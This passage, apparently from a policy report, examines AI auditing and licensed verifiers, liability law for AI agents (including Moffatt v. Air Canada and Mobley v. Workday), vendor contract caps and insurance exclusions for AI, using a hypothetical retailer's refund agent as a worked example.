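Most firms that sell AI assurance have no accreditation for it. The British government counted 524 suppliers in 2024, of which 84 specialised in AI assurance. In a September 2025 roadmap, it judged that general accreditation of these firms would be premature without agreed standards, and preferred to start with professional certification for individual auditors. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to build accreditation programmes for AI auditors, and insurers to use audit reports to speed up underwriting. Using the reports this way depends heavily on accreditation, because an insurer that cannot tell a careful auditor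 from a careless one will have to repeat the work.

### What a certificate is worth in court

A certificate may also matter to a judge. In an American negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A company fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution even though

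*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a shopper asks the retailer's agent how to dry boots after using a waterproofing spray. The agent tells her to put them by the heater, although the spray is flammable. If such advice has a 2% chance each year of causing a fire that does $500,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A filter that replaces the agent's advice with the manufacturer's label would prevent three-quarters of these fires, which is worth $7,500 a year. If the filter costs $4,000, the retailer should have bought it. If it costs $9,000, leaving it out was reasonable under the formula, because the filter would prevent only $7,500 of the $10,000 expected loss.

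Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and juries do not usually calculate anything, but the formula still helps show what a certificate can prove. A test report that covered safety questions is evidence about *P*. A standard that requires a filter, and that most competitors follow, is evidence that *B* is affordable. A certificate for an audit that covered only refunds provides almost no evidence about fires.

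Following common practice is evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence. Hand had already made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A certified retailer could likewise be held liable for not using a cheap, available filter that the standard did not mention.

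The audit can even help the injured shopper. If the auditor reported the missing filter in March and the fire happened in September, the report proves that the retailer knew about the danger and had six months to deal with it.

### Verifiers with a government licence

Several American bills would give an auditor's approval a defined legal effect. They rely on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to verify AI systems. Fathom, which funded the CSIS paper, is the main promoter of this model. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner), a Fathom author says that they and their colleagues developed the model a decade ago. It resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019, in which governments set the goals and license private regulators, which compete to achieve them.

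| | Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Ohio, House Bill 628 | California, Senate Bill 813 as introduced | Great American AI Act, federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | Department of Consumer Protection, at most five verifiers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Who pays for oversight | The department's existing budget | Verifiers, through fees | Verifiers, through fees | Federal funds, plus fees from verifiers and large developers |
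| Compulsory for AI companies | No | No | No | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |
| Legal benefit | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Presumption against liability | Affirmative defence | Immunity for verifiers, none for developers |
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted, starts October 2027 | Not enacted | Not enacted | Replaced by newer bills |

In each case, the company seeking approval would normally pay the verifier for its work, as it pays a certification body now.

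Connecticut is the only one of the four to have enacted a scheme. It replaced a similar pilot that the state had passed earlier in the 2026 session, according to the legislature's analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Under the final version, Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an applicant to become a verifier must define an acceptable level for each risk, choose a measure and set a target. That would supply the pass mark that AIUC-1 and the other main standards leave out. But each verifier proposes its own pass mark, so two verifiers could approve agents with very different failure rates.

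The legal benefit is small. A verified company can present its verification as evidence when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, if the case concerns a risk the verifier was approved to assess. The company cannot use it against the state attorney general. Since a court might well have admitted an ordinary certificate in a private lawsuit anyway, the Act may add little except the prestige of state approval. The Act helps even less with refunds, because a shopper wrongly refused a $50 refund has suffered neither personal injury nor property damage.

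A company that acted recklessly or misled its verifier loses any benefit of verification. The Act does this awkwardly, by removing the entire rule on evidence in such cases, including the ban on using verification against the attorney general. A court would probably not let a reckless company take advantage of the removal of that ban.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers much more. If a verified product causes an injury of the kind its verifier was licensed to assess, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable. To overcome the presumption, the victim needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed a listed form of misconduct, such as misleading the verifier, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. In the spray example, the injured shopper could still lose after showing that the filter would have cost $4,000 and saved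 $7,500, if the retailer had been honest with its verifier and done everything the verifier asked.

Under a similar, earlier bill in California, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence. It stalled in the state Senate. The Ohio bill had hearings on 3 and 11 March 2026, and a Fathom witness supported it at the second, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The committee had not reported the bill by May, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year session ends at the end of the year. Fathom says Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of the idea.

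### From voluntary verification to compulsory audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough to control catastrophic risks, then report to CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, there would be two audits a year.

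Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks are vague. An auditor who can only check compliance with a vague framework will rarely find a violation, so it matters that auditors also check whether the framework is good enough.

The sponsors argue that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (FAQ, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Private verifiers could plausibly hire staff and update tests faster. But the draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, which would reduce that advantage.

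Illinois has stricter audit rules than New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and a state oversight office, and does not require an outside audit. A large developer that serves both states will still need the audit, so New Yorkers may also benefit from the Illinois rule.

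The federal draft would have suspended state laws aimed at AI model development, including the Illinois audit duty, for three years. In exchange, it offered heavier penalties. IAPP compares its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day with state caps of $1 million to $3 million. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million under the federal rule.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the audit provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed independent audits under the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation led a coalition letter to the Senate demanding compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). But no AI bill had reached the House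 floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three competing bills. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verifiers. MONITOR would also require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the new Congress that begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

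Under a voluntary White House arrangement, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The arrangement is non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Judging the auditors' quality will be much harder than checking in January whether the companies have hired them.

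### Will developers shop for a lenient verifier?

The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that if developers choose their verifiers, they will choose lenient ones. Suppose one of Connecticut's five verifiers allows one dangerous answer in 10,000 and another allows ten. A company whose agent gives five will hire the second and receive the same legal benefit as if it had met the stricter limit. The strict verifier loses the customer and has a reason to relax its limit.

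Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could switch to another agency. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. House prices also fell further than the agencies' models allowed for, so leniency was not the only cause of the downgrades.

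Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government can refuse or revoke a licence. Under the Ohio bill, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the attorney general must write conflict-of-interest rules that cover the applicant's funding and board. CSIS recommends that governments license verifiers and speed up work on auditable standards for the verifiers to apply to AI companies. A common standard would help, since verifiers that cannot set their own pass marks have less room to compete by being lenient.

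The record of the credit rating agencies is a strong argument against licensing verifiers without supervising them, but a weaker one against licensing with supervision. American regulators had officially recognised the largest agencies since 1975, and investors relied on that recognition, but it did not guarantee honest ratings. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission real power to supervise the agencies only in 2006, too late to prevent most of the bad ratings.

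A verifier's strictness also depends on what it loses by being wrong. Ohio's attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a verified product causes material harm of the type the verifier was meant to prevent, unless the public interest justifies giving it a chance to fix the problem. That rule could punish good verifiers for bad luck. If a verifier had approved 100 products, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident that year would be 63%. Connecticut's version is more sensible because it allows revocation after an accident only if the accident reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

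The federal draft goes too far the other way by making verifiers immune from claims over losses from models they have audited. Some protection is understandable, because a small audit firm could not survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe. But with full immunity, a careless verifier would have little to fear except CAISI. Trahan's office lists failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance as grounds for revocation, but not accidents.

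The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. These factories already had to pay for pollution audits. Each normally chose its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

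This supports Weil's diagnosis and shows that the problem can be fixed, since auditors behaved quite differently once their customers no longer chose and paid them. None of the four schemes in the table requires random assignment or central payment, though Ohio's attorney general could perhaps require something similar through the conflict rules. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI than for chimneys, because testers disagree about what to measure, but a regulator could still rerun a verifier's test on a sample of approved agents.

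### What happened when New York City required audits

An audit requirement can also fail because companies don't commission the audits. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use software to score or sort job applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

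The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In a study published in 2024 by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with a poor audit result might also prefer not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that does not need an audit from one that is evading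 the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

New York City did little to identify companies that broke its rules on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement, during which the responsible city department received only two complaints. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

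Complaints are a poor way to enforce New York's law, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The federal draft avoids part of the problem by using a revenue threshold, which leaves developers little room to decide that the law does not apply to them. The draft also covers only a handful of companies, so CAISI could check them all. An audit requirement for every retailer with an AI refund agent would be much more like New York's law, and the state would need inspectors to look for missing audits rather than wait for shoppers to complain.

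## Who pays for harm under law and contract

A shopper who complains about the refund agent usually wants money, but she will get it only if someone owes it to her. Liability insurance likewise covers only what the policyholder legally owes, usually along with the cost of defending the claim. If the retailer sends 2,000 disappointed shoppers a voucher out of goodwill, a liability policy will normally pay nothing. It also won't cover the $100,000 a year in mistaken refunds, because that is the retailer's own loss. To recover that money, the retailer needs a good contract with the software company or a different kind of policy.

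### What an injured person has to prove

The agent told the shopper to dry her boots by the heater after using a flammable spray. Suppose the fire did $500,000 of damage to her home.

To succeed in a claim for *negligence*, she must prove that the retailer owed her reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, for example by leaving out the $4,000 filter, and that this failure caused the fire. The filter would have stopped only three-quarters of such fires, so the retailer could argue that it would not have stopped hers.

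*Product liability* depends more on the state of the product than on the conduct of its maker. She would have to show that the agent was defective, roughly meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the fire. She could then win even if the software company had been careful. Many courts in the United States would also ask her to identify a reasonable alternative design, so the cost of the filter would matter again.

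Under *strict liability*, a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. Lawyers often call product liability strict, although the victim still has to prove a defect. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, goes further. If one of the most advanced models caused catastrophic harm, which probably means more than a single house fire, victims would have a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control".

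*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that opaque models and long supply chains make fault and causation hard to prove. The shopper may not know whose model the agent runs on, and the agent may give a different answer if she asks again. Her best evidence is the conversation log, which the retailer holds.

Product liability also rarely covers purely financial losses. It could cover damage from the fire, but a shopper who has lost a $50 refund has to rely on contract law, consumer law or a claim that the retailer misled her.

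### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but got no refund.

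In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal awarded the damages for *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. It did not order the airline to honour the policy its chatbot had invented, though people often describe the case that way. The airline still paid about what it would have paid under that policy, because the tribunal set the damages at the gap between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares.

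The distinction matters more for the retailer. Suppose the agent tells a shopper on day 10 that she has 90 days to return her unworn boots, and she waits until day 40, when the real deadline has passed. She has lost a refund she could have had. If she had first asked on day 40, she would already have been too late, and the same false answer might have cost her only the postage.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also invoked its contract terms but never produced them, so the case does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it from liability.

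The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Business Law Today also points out that this was not a court decision. But the reasoning is ordinary, and courts would probably reach the same result on similar facts. The time and effort a claim takes is a more serious obstacle for customers. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812.

### Workday and the software vendor

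In the chatbot case, the deployer had to pay. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, tests whether people who never bought the software can also hold its vendor responsible. Workday sells the software and employers use it to sort job applications, although CSIS calls Workday the deployer.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools and received no offers. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination against Workday, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). It allowed claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, to proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency,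 but found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent.

In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective claim. Mobley had only to meet a "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law gives applicants no claim for disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have ruled the same way. In June, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed (People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026)).

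More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections, but a rejected applicant has little way of knowing which features an employer had switched on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

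If Mobley wins, vendors of hiring software will owe money directly to people they have no contract with. The same rule may not apply to the refund agent's maker, because American discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents and ordinary refund disputes fall under other law.

### Europe's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A victim can sue the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, which could be a foundation model. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this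 is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

This makes the shopper's claim over the fire much easier, provided that bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's preamble excludes mere information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old rules, ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its health tip, which mistakenly told her to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. A software company would compare its agent to the newspaper, and the shopper would reply that software that generates dangerous instructions has malfunctioned. The shopper seems to have the better argument, but courts have not settled the question.

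The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a refused refund or a rejected job application. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those cases by letting a court presume that a company's proven carelessness led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

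Some critics had wanted a stronger law. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Directive* objected that victims would still have to prove fault, and recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI. The withdrawal leaves fault-based claims to the national laws of 27 countries, so a rejected applicant may have to prove more in Lisbon than in Berlin.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general statute on liability for AI. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective goods without proof of fault, but it is doubtful whether software alone counts as goods. Most claims therefore depend on negligence and contract. When a supplier's standard terms limit its liability to another business, the limit usually has to be reasonable.

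St Albans council tested that rule in the 1990s, after faulty software from the computer company ICL led the council to set a local tax too low. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. English courts have upheld other caps, especially between businesses of similar strength, so a British retailer cannot assume a court would reject one.

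American liability law is mostly common law, which judges develop case by case and varies by state. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued a chatbot's developer. A federal court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claim reached a jury.

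Members of Congress disagree about whether to shift losses toward or away from AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing developers. Under the bill, deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The RISE Act would protect developers that publish their models' specifications and known failures, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would keep their existing duties (VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

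Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

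That would clearly fit a case in which an agent breaks into another company's systems, but telling a shopper to put her boots by the heater is less clearly an action "against" her. Because the bill concerns frontier AI, the duty would probably fall on the foundation model's maker, not on the software company that built the refund agent.

### What the contracts do

A shopper can sue the retailer, but the retailer then has to recover its money from its suppliers, whose contracts usually limit how much it can get. OpenAI's standard business terms, as quoted by CSIS, cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, also cited by CSIS, such contracts typically contain no performance warranties, so the vendor does not promise that the model will be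 right.

Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google give customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's loss, against intellectual property claims. If a publisher sued over text that the refund agent had copied into its answers, the model's maker could have to pay more than a year's fees. Such promises usually carry conditions, and this one would protect the software company, so the retailer would need a matching promise from its own supplier. The providers may accept this risk and not others because they chose the training data and would have to fight the copyright question anyway. According to CSIS, these indemnities do not cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud or regulatory penalties.

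A cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. The shopper whose house burned down could still sue the model's maker for the full $500,000 if the law gave her a claim. Some vendors require the customer to indemnify them against outsiders' claims, which shifts the loss back to the customer.

### The refund agent under a twelve-month cap

Suppose the retailer pays the software company $20,000 a month for the agent, and the software company pays the model's maker $4,000 a month to run it. Both contracts have the twelve-month cap. A faulty model update then causes the agent to tell shoppers, before they buy, that they can return worn boots for 90 days. About 5,000 shoppers who relied on this send back pairs that the retailer cannot resell. Refunds averaging $110 each come to $550,000, and handling the claims costs another $50,000.

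| | After 12 months of payments | After 5 months of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Retailer bears | $360,000 | $500,000 |
| Software company bears | $192,000 | $80,000 |
| Model's maker bears | $48,000 | $20,000 |

The model's maker caused the loss but pays at most 8% of it. The retailer recovers less if the failure comes early, when it has paid less in fees and probably knows least about the agent.

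Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if a false answer breaches both contracts. Without a promise about accuracy, the retailer may recover nothing. The same is true of the everyday mistakes, even though their $100,000 annual cost is well under a $240,000 cap. If the software company had promised no more than one mistaken refund in 5,000 conversations, the retailer could claim for the 1,600 mistakes above that limit, worth $80,000. For ordinary errors, the retailer should therefore negotiate the accuracy promise before the cap.

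### Are these terms fair?

Developers can argue, as CSIS explains, that the risk is uncertain, that nobody has enough data to price it, and that a company that cannot price its own exposure can hardly take on its customers' as well. They can add that they don't control how customers use a model, since the retailer decides whether the agent may pay out money, and how much. If the boots failure had a 5% chance of happening each year, full liability would cost the model's maker an average of $30,000 a year on a customer that pays it $48,000. The maker would have to charge over 60% more to cover this, and a careful retailer might prefer the cheaper model with capped liability.

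Critics reply that a contract can move the $30,000 to someone else but cannot eliminate it. A small retailer knows even less about the model than its maker does, and one bad year could bankrupt it. Customers also have limited choice over terms. According to CSIS, there are only a handful of leading providers, and even large companies report accepting terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers. CSIS also cites a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that most businesses face standard clauses shifting liability away from large AI vendors.

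The developers' case is strongest for losses that depend on how the customer uses the model. It is much weaker for a faulty update, which the developer could have tested before release but the retailer could not.

Some reformers would ban the clauses. Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes voiding business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, and a Senate proposal would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A higher cap for faults in a supplier's own product would be less drastic, but it could hurt the company between the model's maker and the customer. If both contracts capped liability at three years' fees, at the full annual rate, the retailer in the boots example could recover all $600,000. The model's maker would pay $144,000 of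 that, and the software company would bear the other $456,000, nearly two years of the retailer's fees.

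## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Under the twelve-month caps, the retailer bears at least $360,000 of the $600,000 loss from the invented returns policy for worn boots. Whether an insurer pays any of that depends on which insurance policies the retailer has bought and on their wording, which until recently seldom mentioned AI.

### The policies a business already has

Most American businesses carry *general liability* insurance. Its Coverage A pays when a business is legally responsible for injuring someone or damaging their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copying someone's work in an advertisement. *Errors and omissions* (E&O) insurance, also called professional liability, pays for customers' financial losses from mistakes in a service, and software suppliers buy a version called tech E&O. *Cyber* insurance pays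 for the costs of computer break-ins and data leaks, including investigation and lost business. *Directors and officers* (D&O) insurance protects a company's leaders when investors or regulators accuse them of misconduct, and *employment practices* insurance covers claims such as discrimination.

Policies that neither mention nor exclude AI may still pay for losses it causes, which insurers call *silent cover*. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced and falls under such policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. The table applies that principle to the retailer's agents.

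| What an agent does | Policy most likely to pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice that burns down a shopper's house | General liability, Coverage A | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| Tells shoppers that a rival sells counterfeit boots | General liability, Coverage B | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| Sends one shopper's order history to another | Cyber | Whether a leak without a break-in counts |
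| Pays refunds to a thief who tricked it | Crime or cyber | Whether tricking software counts as fraud under the policy |
| Promises returns the retailer never allowed | E&O, if the retailer has it | Whether refunds count as damages |
| Rejects older job applicants | Employment practices | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| Saves less money than directors told investors | D&O | Whether the directors knew |

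A business finds out how much its silent cover protects it only when it makes a claim. CSIS reports that a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The ruling shows how much protection a company can lose when a court applies old policies to a new kind of claim, though the case was not about AI agents.

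### How one mistake falls between policies

The retailer might collect nothing from any of its policies for the worn-boots failure, even if none of them excludes AI. General liability does not apply because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Nobody broke into a computer or leaked data, so the cyber insurer will probably refuse too. D&O insurance would matter only if investors sued, and employment insurance is irrelevant. E&O insurance comes closest to covering the loss, but a shop that sells boots may never have bought any. If it has, the insurer could argue that honouring a promised refund is an ordinary cost of doing business.

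The software company's tech E&O policy might pay if the retailer sued, but the contract's $240,000 cap would also limit the insurance payout.

Fenwick calls this "gap risk" and warns that it grows when insurers narrow each policy separately. An insurer can narrow a policy without adding a conspicuous AI exclusion, for example by changing a definition or the application questions. It can also set a *sublimit*, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. A retailer with a $5 million cyber policy might recover at most $250,000 for an AI loss.

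A large company can fill some gaps with a *captive*, an insurer that it owns and funds. Fenwick suggests having the captive pay when an AI exclusion or sublimit stops another policy from paying. The company then has a planned source of money, but it still bears the loss unless the captive passes some of it to a reinsurer. A small business could hardly afford to set up a captive.

### Three standard exclusions

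The data company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO, no relation to the standards body), which writes the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional *endorsements*, pages that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes them.

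| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

If the retailer's policy includes CG 40 48, the insurer should still pay for the house fire but not for the false statement about the rival. With CG 40 47, it could refuse both. Neither form affects the 5,000 worn-boots refunds, because general liability insurance did not cover them anyway. The new forms therefore matter to the retailer mainly for rare, expensive accidents rather than the agent's everyday mistakes.

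CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is only a few lines long and defines generative AI as any machine-based system that learns from data and can produce content or responses. That clearly includes a chatbot. It may also include a model that only gives each refund request a fraud score, since a score is arguably a response. AI Central's *The coverage gap* takes the definition to include automated decision-making tools, while Big "I" distinguishes generative AI from systems that process data and make decisions.

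Another likely dispute concerns how closely the AI must be connected to the harm. All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts a new generation of coverage disputes. Gallagher, a broker, warns in *What construction companies should know* that the wording may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to write the cleaning rota, the chatbot leaves out Friday, and a shopper slips on a dirty floor. A year ago this would have been a routine claim, but with CG 40 47 attached to the policy, the insurer has an argument for refusing it. American courts often read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, but many have also interpreted "arising out of" broadly, so the result could vary by state.

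Insurers have a reasonable motive for the exclusions. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. A premium based on occasional human mistakes would not account for that risk.

### "Any actual or alleged use"

W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, has gone considerably further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, which removes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". (Fiduciary insurance covers the people who manage employee benefit plans.)

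The exclusion also defines AI broadly. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), the definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, which governments wanted to be broad so that their principles would not miss anything. In an exclusion, a broad definition works against the policyholder because it could include a spam filter or a sales forecasting tool.

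The word "alleged" may be worse for the policyholder. Suppose investors sue the retailer's directors for overpaying for a warehouse, and one sentence in the complaint claims that the directors relied on an AI forecast. The insurer could refuse to pay for the directors' lawyers even if no such forecast existed. CSIS calls this wording excessive and wants state insurance commissioners to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be before insurers copy the wording into new policy forms.

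A court might refuse to apply the exclusion so literally. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports lawyers' warnings that such exclusions could make some cover illusory, and that courts have not settled how broadly they apply. But the directors would need to pay their lawyers while the court decided.

### Filing an exclusion is not the same as using it

American insurers usually need a state regulator's permission, or must at least file the form, before adding a new exclusion to an ordinary policy. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, mostly using the three ISO forms. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests, and PYMNTS reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative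 AI exclusion records in force.

These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, and it is allowed but not required to use a form that is in force. AI Central reports that AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion. Other insurers may also want exclusions available in case claims rise.

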